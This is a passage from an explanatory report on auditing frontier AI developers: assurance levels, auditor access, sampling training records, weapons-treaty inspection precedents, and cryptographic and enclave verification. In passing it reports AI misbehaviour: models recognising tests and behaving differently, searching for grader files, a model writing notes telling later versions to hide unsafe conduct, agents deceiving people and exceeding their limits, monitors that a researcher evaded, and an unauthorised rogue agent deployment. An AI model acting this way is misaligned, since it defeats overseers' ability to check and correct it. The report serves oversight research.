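Alder then reads a draft and corrects factual errors, such as a wrong version number, but should have no say over the conclusions. In current practice, developers have more power than that. OpenAI reviews outside assessments for confidentiality and accuracy, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The contract terms it published with that document require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and don't list the grounds for refusal. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's (2026) post about its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

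Finally, the auditor reports the scope, evidence, conclusions and level of confidence, and the conditions under which the conclusions expire. If Alder changes its filter a week later, the 97% figure may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues suggest timing checks according to how quickly things change. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically.

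An outside audit may establish only how a model compares with others. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release versions. On its *Scheming research* page, Apollo reports finding no evidence that the model poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than those baselines. (Scheming is the covert pursuit of aims that the developer didn't intend.) That finding would hold even if all the models compared were risky.

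### Why testing the final model is not enough

An auditor can be right about one product and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it. All four could happen at Alder:

- *Portfolio blindness.* The auditor examines the public chatbot, while Alder's engineers use a research model with wider permissions and no biology filter.
- *Configuration drift.* The model stays the same, but Alder connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter after the audit.
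- *Safe parts in an unsafe whole.* Every conversation passes the filter on its own, and a user combines the answers into something dangerous.
- *Mismatched security.* Alder guards its public service well but keeps the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on a poorly protected server. A thief could run the stolen model without any monitor.

The last of these has precedents, since at least two frontier AI companies have had research stolen from them.

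For these reasons Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company, including its models, security systems, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware records can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned, because training uses a great deal of computing power. Knowing how the company makes decisions helps auditors judge the other evidence. For example, a safety report deserves less trust if its author's bonus depended on the release date.

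In July 2026 Apollo Research argued that tests of the final model won't be enough to assess the risk of scheming, and that outsiders should also examine the training run that produced it. They would look at earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training), the model's attempts at its training tasks, the scores those attempts earned, and how staff responded to warning signs. A model that learns during training to hide its misbehaviour may look fine at the end, even if earlier versions misbehaved openly. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments, so it stands to benefit from demand for them, but the events of July 2026 support its case. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an audit tied to public releases would have missed it.

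### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors who examine more of a company need more time, money and trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that shows readers of an audit how much the auditor examined and what the auditor accepted without checking. The costs in the table are loose estimates, and the dates are the proposal's projections as of January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
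|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor examines one system. Alder would provide several versions of it, let the auditor switch off the filters, and supply some internal documents and a few interviews. The auditor accepts most of what Alder's staff say without checking it. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and obvious gaps between Alder's policies and its documents, but not to find a system that Alder hasn't disclosed.

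At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, including partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor reruns some of Alder's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. Such an audit can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. Its conclusions still depend on the samples being representative and on Alder not actively deceiving the auditor.

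AAL-3 removes most of the second assumption. Auditors have full access to every model, may examine any decision or process, and monitor training and deployment continuously over several years. They could detect most concealment, including a large undisclosed training run. They would have to assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

AAL-4 is for cases where the auditee may be doing everything it can to cheat, as in a treaty between rival states. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering, check cryptographic records and offer rewards to whistleblowers. An entirely new method of evasion could still go undetected.

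Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they are well informed about what is practical but may be optimistic about it. Their dates for the top two levels depend on large investments that they call for but cannot guarantee.

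### Black-box, white-box and organisational access

With black-box access, an auditor can send a model prompts and read its answers, much as a customer does. Most evaluators had only this at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, including its weights and its activations, the signals it produces while working on an answer. It usually lets the auditor retrain the model too. Grey-box access lies between the two. Organisational access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, incident records, meeting notes and staff.

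Casper and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for giving auditors more than black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with white-box access can mount stronger attacks, study how the model arrives at an answer, and retrain it to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents and data from development, which help them question the process and design better tests. Apollo Research says on its page about the paper that white-box techniques are likely to be necessary for the most dangerous systems.

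A newer reason is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, puts the rate at 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in models from experimental reinforcement learning. Some searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. The rates depend heavily on the test. For example, Apollo, where Hobbhahn works, had reported in March 2025 that Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation.

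The effect of test awareness on behaviour matters more than its exact rate. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being in a test, and less when researchers added it. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two risks. A model might underperform on purpose so that its developer releases it without the safeguards its real abilities require. It might also cooperate in tests and then act to preserve itself once a company has given it access to sensitive systems.

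An auditor who can only send prompts has no good way to rerun the experiment Hobbhahn describes, because it involves changing what the model believes about its situation. Apollo Research (2026) cites models' awareness of being tested as a reason to give auditors white-box access, but nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its activations. Records of ordinary internal work also help, because a model repairing a company's code has less reason to suspect a test.

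Actual arrangements have slowly been moving in this direction. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. It also answered questions about facts that METR couldn't see for itself. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an earlier "assurance checklist" of this type for GPT-5. OpenAI's answers to it made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. Such answers are useful and easy to provide, but METR has to take them largely on trust.

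### Testing the claim that training did not reward subversion

Broad access is most useful when the auditor knows what would prove a claim wrong. In a pilot agreed with OpenAI in November 2026, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, which here means covertly working against the developer's intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the claims. The first is "Training did not incentivize subversion." The others are that strong tests don't bring subversion out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

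In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a task is impossible, and an honest attempt scores 0 while an attempt that secretly alters the test to make it appear to pass scores 1. The training then pushes the model towards tampering, although nobody wanted that. So the auditor must check whether subversive attempts scored higher than the model's other attempts at the same task.

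According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, training attempts with available reasoning and scores, and the ability to question intermediate checkpoints. With material like that, an auditor could look for the following:

| Evidence | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
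| A random sample of training attempts, with their scores | Subversive attempts are rare and score no better than honest ones | Subversive attempts score better |
| Subversive attempts that the auditor writes and submits to the grader | The grader marks them down | The grader gives them full marks |
| Checkpoints from throughout the run | Subversion stays equally rare or becomes rarer | Subversion becomes more common, especially after a faulty task |
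| Records of what staff did about problems | Staff repaired faulty graders and retested the model | Staff saw the warnings and carried on |

If subversion becomes more common during training, the cause may be a faulty grader, or the model may have become capable enough to act on a habit it picked up earlier. The auditor could ask the developer to retrain from an early checkpoint without the task with the suspect grader and see whether subversion still becomes more common, though this would be expensive for a large model.

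A fall in visible subversion can also be misleading. If the developer penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model may have stopped cheating or just stopped writing about it. METR recommends that developers examine whether training suppresses evidence of worse misalignment.

OpenAI has published a finding, also reported by UA.News, that GPT-5.6 Sol started writing notes during training that told later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unsafe conduct from users. This shows that something like subversion occurred. To decide whether training encouraged it, an auditor would need to know how the attempts containing those notes scored.

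### How many records an auditor must read

A large training run produces far more attempts than anyone can read, so the auditor takes a sample. If a fraction f of the records show misconduct, and a reviewer who sees such a record recognises it with probability d, then one random record reveals misconduct with probability f·d. The chance that n random records reveal at least one case is

1 − (1 − f·d)^n

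Suppose one record in a thousand shows misconduct (f = 0.001) and the auditor recognises 80% of the cases they read (d = 0.8). The auditor then has about a 55% chance of finding the problem after reading 1,000 records, and about a 98% chance after reading 5,000. They need to read roughly 3,750 records for a 95% chance.

The result depends heavily on d. If models hide their misconduct well and the reviewer recognises only one case in ten, a review of 5,000 records has a 39% chance of finding at least one case. Apollo's fourth claim, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, is in effect a claim about d. An auditor can estimate d by planting known cases among the records and counting how many the reviewers catch, though planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

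An auditor can also use the formula to work out how much misconduct an audit could have missed. If the auditor finds none in 1,000 records and d is 0.8, misconduct could still be present in up to about 0.37% of all records, at 95% confidence. In a run of ten million attempts, that is up to about 37,000 cases.

An employee who knows which training task caused trouble can save an auditor from reviewing thousands of records. Suppose all the misconduct occurs in one task that accounts for 1% of the records, and a tenth of that task's records show it. An auditor who picks that task needs to review only 50 of its records for a 98% chance of finding a case. Those 50 records provide no evidence about the other tasks, so the auditor still needs a random sample.

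The formula for the chance of detection does not apply if the auditee chooses the records. If a developer removes the bad records before handing over 5,000 others, the chance of detection is zero. Even an honest selection can distort the result. The first transcripts that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could use them to study the attack but not to estimate how common such behaviour was. The auditor should draw the random numbers and check the list of records against independent evidence, such as the computing power the run used. Brundage and colleagues recommend both computing records and random sampling of logs as safeguards against selective disclosure.

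### METR's exercise in early 2026

In the broadest outside assessment to date, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It published the results in May as its first Frontier Risk Report. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. The *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR divided this question into three parts.

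In the first part, METR assessed the agents' abilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure), and information from the companies about how they use agents. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

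For the second part, whether agents would attempt harm, METR relied mostly on real incidents from public reports, private reports by the companies, and cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

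Third, METR examined whether monitoring would stop them. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors did not cover the researcher's private planning notes. If they had, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The most advanced models need written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR judged that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work.

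METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

On the AAL scale, the exercise falls between the first two levels. METR had unusually wide access and examined companies as well as models, but part of its argument about monitoring depends on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. The July attack on Hugging Face loosely fits METR's first conclusion, since hundreds of agents acted together without permission. It doesn't test the conclusion about hiding from an active investigation, because OpenAI wasn't conducting one at the time.

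The exercise also shows one way to keep an audit current. For its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June, METR asked OpenAI to update its answers on key points from the exercise's questionnaire. METR lists a second full exercise for August to October 2026.

### Do audits without settled standards give false comfort?

Some critics worry that an audit of this type helps the company's reputation more than it helps safety, because the company can announce that outsiders have examined it and few people will read far enough to learn how little those outsiders saw. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that the assessors at OpenAI have very narrow access. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that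 the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that evaluations assume that the evaluators have thought of all the important threats, that their test tasks resemble the real danger, and that they have drawn out everything the model can do. They judge that many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified. Detailed testing rules from a professional body would not by themselves make the assumptions true.

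Even an audit done under detailed standards can miss serious problems. Financial auditing has had such standards for decades, yet Enron and Wirecard collapsed in scandal after auditors had approved their accounts. Brundage and colleagues describe a lasting "expectations gap" in that field, in which the public believes an audit rules out fraud while auditors promise less.

The objection applies much more strongly to audits that find nothing wrong than to those that find problems. METR didn't need an agreed standard to show that its researcher could disable a company's monitors, and the company could start repairing them at once. But a finding that nothing is wrong is only as reliable as the search behind it. Waiting for settled standards would avoid false reassurance, but it would also mean giving up discoveries like METR's. It would probably delay the standards too, because people learn what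 to require by doing audits.

Auditors can limit the false reassurance by following Barnett and Thiergart's advice that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. An audit report could list each assumption, the evidence for it and the questions the auditor couldn't examine. "Within three weeks, and without access to the training records, we found no sign of subversion" is harder to use in advertising than "independently audited". A company can still quote only the favorable part, so the auditor needs the right to correct the company in public.

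## Inspecting a programme without exposing its secrets

To find out whether Alder's training rewarded deception, an auditor has to read the code that scores the model's attempts. Birch would also like to read that code because it would help Birch train a better model. Alder may have any of three reasons for keeping such material secret, and they call for different protections.

| Reason for secrecy | Example at Alder | What could go wrong | Suitable protection |
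|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | The code that scores training attempts | An auditor passes it to Birch, or later goes to work there | Contracts that limit its use; auditors with no ties to competitors |
| Security against theft | The model's weights | A thief breaks into the auditor's computers | No copies outside Alder, or only inside sealed hardware |
| Danger of the information itself | Answers that explain how to make a pathogen | Any reader could misuse them | Very few readers, all vetted; omission from the public report |

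A non-disclosure agreement helps protect commercial secrets because Alder can sue an auditor who breaks it. It does little against a thief, who hasn't signed it, and a lawsuit can't undo the leak of a recipe for a pathogen. A locked room keeps thieves away from the scoring code, but an auditor who remembers how the code works can still describe it to Birch.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If Alder sees the questions, they may end up in its training data, and the next model will score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models it tested.

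The evidence an inspector needs is often itself a trade secret. The American rules on chemical weapons inspections, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), classify research data, plant designs, processes and operating methods as confidential business information. An inspector at a vaccine factory may need to know its capacity to judge whether it could make more than its customers need. A competitor could use the same figure to estimate the factory's sales. In AI, knowing how much computing power went into a training run helps an auditor judge what the model might be able to do, but it also lets a rival estimate the cost of catching up. If developers withheld everything commercially sensitive, inspectors would therefore lose much of the evidence they need.

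### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors routinely visit declared chemical plants. A government that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection, which may take place at an undeclared site. Managed access is the set of rules that lets inspectors settle the question while the inspected state shields unrelated secrets. The treaty text, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the procedure:

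1. The accusing state names the site and the suspected violation. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. No citizen of either state may be on the team.
2. The inspected state may propose a wider boundary than the one requested. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the wider boundary stands.
3. Within 12 hours of the landing, the inspected state starts recording every vehicle that leaves. The inspectors take over when they arrive. They may inspect departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars.
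4. Site staff give the inspectors a map and point out what they consider sensitive. The inspectors then write a plan.
5. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see, and access must begin within 108 hours of the landing. The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may have the inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random. It may also limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals, or the products they break down into, are present.
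6. The inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has shielded is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.
7. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. The report covers the facts and how much access the inspectors had. Sensitive details go into an appendix that stays with the OPCW. The inspected state may ask for confidential material to be left out, but the OPCW's staff decide.

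The limit on chemical analysis is the cleverest part, because it lets inspectors detect a nerve agent in a sample without learning the formula of a new pesticide. The main weakness is the delay of four and a half days, which is long enough to clean a room, although the watch on the gates makes it harder to move equipment out.

No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how the full procedure would work against a determined cheat. Routine inspections use milder versions of the same protections. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that helps American companies prepare for them, advises companies to plan the inspectors' tour in advance to avoid sensitive areas. The OPCW (2008) sorts confidential information into three classes by factors such as how much someone else could gain from its disclosure.

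### Why the biological weapons talks collapsed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement, to provide for them. The draft included annual declarations of relevant facilities, investigations of suspected violations, and short visits to declared sites that were not under suspicion. Its rules on managed access were nearly identical to those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

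On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol and ruled out any attempt to amend it. The talks then collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger reported for the Arms Control Association. Mahley made two main objections in his statement, printed in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001).

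One objection was that inspections would not catch cheats. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and almost any sizeable biology laboratory could be turned to weapons work. Inspectors would visit only a small fraction of these sites, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, had made a related point two weeks earlier in a hearing published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002). He testified that a militarily useful chemical arsenal takes many tons of agent, while a biological one takes pounds, which could be made in a small, unremarkable room. The same work may also be legal or illegal depending on its purpose.

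The other objection was that visits would expose secrets. Mahley argued that knowing a company's production capacity, or even how it arranges its equipment, could be valuable to a competitor. If the company hid all of this, it might look guilty, and a rival could exploit the suspicion. He also feared for the American biodefence programme, the largest any participant had described.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against the Biological Weapons Convention protocol to protect trade secrets. The industry's published objections were narrower. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) sets out the joint views of the industry association PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists. PhRMA accepted declarations and investigations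 of suspected violations, but opposed visits without suspicion because it thought them too risky for confidential information and for a site's reputation. Both groups wanted each private site's manager, rather than the government, to decide what inspectors could see. Managers know best what is confidential, but this arrangement would also let the manager of a guilty site limit what inspectors saw.

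Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, answered the American statement point by point. They had long supported the protocol. The United States would have received at most seven random visits a year, each by up to four people for up to two days, while its Food and Drug Administration made about 22,000 inspections a year. Pearson and colleagues argued that the visits were meant to build confidence rather than catch cheats, though a cheat could not be sure a visit would miss the evidence. They also quoted Mahley's testimony of September 2000 that the United States had lost no sensitive secrets through chemical inspections. He was then confident of achieving equal protection in biology by the time a protocol was in place.

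Pearson and colleagues list eleven reports of practice visits between 1996 and 2000, in countries including Britain, Brazil, Iran, Germany and Australia. The sites included vaccine plants, a pharmaceutical research facility and two biodefence facilities. They conclude that visits posed minimal risk to secrets. The trials are better evidence than either side's predictions, but the hosts were governments opening facilities in their own countries, and a cooperative rehearsal is a weak test of what a hostile visitor could learn. The trials also did not test whether visitors would find a hidden weapons programme, so they weakened Mahley's objection about secrecy but not his objection about detection.

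Trials of their own might have persuaded American companies. A 1999 bill had proposed such trials, and after the collapse, CSIS, a Washington think tank, brought together more than a dozen industry scientists and managers to plan some.

The protocol might have failed even with American support. More than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed the draft as the basis for a final text, but the Acronym Institute reported suspicions that some had done so only to gain political advantage before the expected American refusal. Mahley quoted another delegation that wanted every reference to confidential business information deleted. The members were still discussing verification in October 2025, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

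Mahley's two objections reinforce each other, because if an inspection will find nothing, it isn't worth even a small leak. An AI company could make the same argument against an audit. The argument is weaker for training frontier models, which takes large data centres that are about as hard to hide as a chemical plant. It is stronger for retraining a stolen model to remove its safeguards, which takes far less equipment.

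### Rooms, devices and intermediaries

AI auditors can use many of the inspectors' methods without new technology. Alder could let two of the auditor's five staff read the scoring code on its premises, using a laptop with no network connection and without their phones. The two would tell their colleagues what they concluded but not how the code works. Brundage and colleagues recommend restricting some material in this way. They also suggest publishing a shortened report and giving the full one to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator. They note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers on carefully controlled terms.

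These measures have drawbacks. Two people may miss a problem that a third would have recognised. Somebody also has to check the auditors' notes for secrets before they leave the room, and if Alder does this, it can delete an embarrassing finding along with the code. Under the chemical treaty, the inspectorate makes the final decision. In an AI audit, a neutral intermediary whom both sides accept, such as a retired engineer, could read the disputed passage and decide whether it reveals a trade secret or only a failure.

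The intermediary might one day be an AI system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI could review sensitive information so that no outside person has to, but only if AI becomes capable and safe enough. The mistakes that AI readers made in the Hugging Face investigation are a reason to wait. According to the same paper, governments that need verification soon will probably have to rely on low-tech methods.

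### Committing to records

A cryptographic commitment lets Alder fix its records on a certain date without showing them to anyone. It uses a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make a different file that gives the same one. Suppose Alder has four training records, A, B, C and D:

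1. Alder attaches a long random number to each record, so that nobody can test guesses about its contents, and hashes each one.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, which gives a string called AB. It does the same with C and D to get CD.
3. It joins AB and CD, hashes them, and sends the final string to the auditor on 1 March.
4. In September the auditor picks record C at random.
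5. Alder hands over record C with its random number, the hash of D and the string AB.
6. The auditor hashes C, combines it with the hash of D to get CD, combines that with AB, and compares the result with the string from March.

If Alder had changed a score in C after 1 March, the two strings would differ. The auditor has read one record and learned nothing about the contents of the others. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Even with ten million records, Alder would have to supply only 24 hashes with each record the auditor checks. The auditor could check 5,000 records and leave 99.95% of the collection unread.

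The match proves that Alder had this version of record C on 1 March. The record could still be inaccurate, and Alder could have thrown away a fifth record in February. Alder should therefore commit to its records throughout training, perhaps every hour, before anyone knows which of them will look bad.

### Running a test inside a secure enclave

A commitment still requires the auditor to read the chosen records. A secure enclave lets Alder and the auditor run a test together without either seeing the other's material. The enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, using a key derived from secrets the manufacturer built in.

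Alder and the auditor each compare that signed hash with the hash of the software they agreed on. If it matches, Alder sends the enclave its encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down. The signature proves that the agreed software was running. If that software is sound, the result came from the model and questions the two sides loaded. Both sides must still trust that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer aren't conspiring against them.

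*Attestable Audits* (2025) extends the method to customers. The enclave issues a signed statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result, so a customer can later check that the model answering a question is the one that was audited. But the audit runs only on smaller or compressed models, so the developer has to convince people that the result also holds for the full model.

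The pilots so far have been small. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined, working with the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic, tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported a more realistic trial on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, supplied unpublished prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other harms. AVERI, an auditing research institute, encrypted the prompts and graded the answers. AVERI's whole test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

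Trask and colleagues call this the first use of the technology to protect one organisation's frontier-class model and another's private test at the same time. The protection was incomplete. Google could not rebuild its software entirely from open components, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service and verified the chip's signature, so AVERI had to trust the company that the enclave was supposed to protect it from. Half of the paper's authors work at Google, though the paper describes these gaps plainly.

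The paper gives no price and no number of prompts. Its figure of less than 5% for the extra computing comes from a 2023 Nvidia publication, not from the pilot. It reports that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

The largest models don't fit on one chip. Storing a trillion parameters at one byte each would take 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Trask and colleagues name protected clusters of many machines as their next step. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the extra encryption may slow some work unacceptably, and that an auditor may learn little about a job spread over many chips from a trustworthy output from one of them.

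### Proving a computation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it removes the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method in which a developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, then attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it.

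The developer's software makes the proof by turning the model's calculations into a very large set of equations. The checker tests combinations of them at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The weights stay hidden throughout. An auditor could use such proofs to confirm that the model Alder sells is the one that passed the audit. The proofs would not show that the model is safe or that the auditors asked good questions.

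Making the proofs is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. One proof took 388 seconds to make and about 2.4 seconds to check. Making proofs for a test of 5,000 prompts would take over 22 days on the same equipment. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, one proof for a trillion-parameter model would take about 15 hours.

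The same paper offers a much faster method, which checks a path through the network instead of every calculation. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12, but each proof reveals some of the model's weights. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work by layer so that many computers can make parts of the proof at once, and reports proof sizes for models about as wide as the smallest GPT-2. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* claims to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with proofs of constant size and constant checking time, though even a short proof can take very long to make.

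Proving how a developer trained a model is harder still. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the proving time for models of up to 13 billion parameters by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding up the times. Its benchmarks process one sequence of 512 tokens (words or word fragments) at a time. A training run on ten trillion tokens contains about 20 billion such sequences. Full proofs of frontier training are therefore impractical for now, although an auditor might ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen steps.

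### What the developer never supplied

Suppose Alder secretly trains a second model in another data centre. Its commitments for the first model will still match, the enclave will run the agreed test, and every proof will be valid. These methods can authenticate the data Alder supplies but cannot by themselves reveal what it withholds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges the same limit for its proposal, tamper-resistant devices that would verify how developers use AI chips. The devices could reveal nothing about data centres that don't have them, so an arms race might continue there in secret. Mahley's objection about undeclared laboratories applies here too.

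Finding the second model takes physical evidence or human sources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses inspections for hidden computing clusters, protection and rewards for whistleblowers, and tracking chips as they change owners. It also draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their declared designs. The same check could show whether a data centre has hidden rooms. Electricity use may help distinguish training from serving customers, but it is too coarse to show what a developer is training. Inspections become harder if developers spread training over many small sites, but whistleblowers and chip tracking could still work.

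Closer monitoring can expose more secrets, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites. Inspectors could then watch the AI closely without seeing unrelated work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state cover sensitive equipment, but inspectors can watch the site's exits. An AI auditor could do something similar by requiring a developer to keep all its logs from the day it agrees to the audit and to account for every chip it owns or rents. If those chips ran at full power all year and the records explain only half of the work, the auditor can ask about the other half before reading any of the developer's code.

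## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company, with access to its internal systems, records or staff. An auditor who can't account for half of a developer's computing will probably get an answer sooner by working there. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic, in an essay in which he also called for slower growth in AI capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching promise that day.

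Altman offered evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic wrote of access "comparable to an employee's". According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic's arrangement would let evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to staff directly. Amodei said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters.

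OpenAI also said in September that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. Employees do not work this way. A safety engineer who sees something odd in another team's records can often ask about it, while an assessor with a fixed scope needs permission. OpenAI's principles therefore already implied a narrower role for assessors than Altman's phrase did.

### The evaluators' own conditions

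On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluation credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five requirements:

- *Independence.* AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and pay it nothing that depends on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
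- *Several evaluators.* Each company admits more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- *Transparency.* Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact a report only within a time limit, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
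- *Protection from retaliation.* An unflattering finding must not expose the evaluator to a punitive lawsuit or cost it its funding.
- *Access.* Evaluators get what the company's highly privileged employees get, including the systems, data and rooms open to senior staff who do similar risk assessments, and candid one-on-one conversations. The company may shield its customers' sensitive data.

The access condition is stricter than "employee-like", since an ordinary employee may never see a model's training records. More than 200 researchers, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the letter by October. Some signatories, including the chief executive of the research lab Transluce and a policy specialist at METR, work for organisations that wanted to be embedded, so they had an interest in generous terms. But they wrote the conditions two months before OpenAI signed its main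 agreements, so the letter is a fair standard for judging those agreements.

### A summer trial at OpenAI

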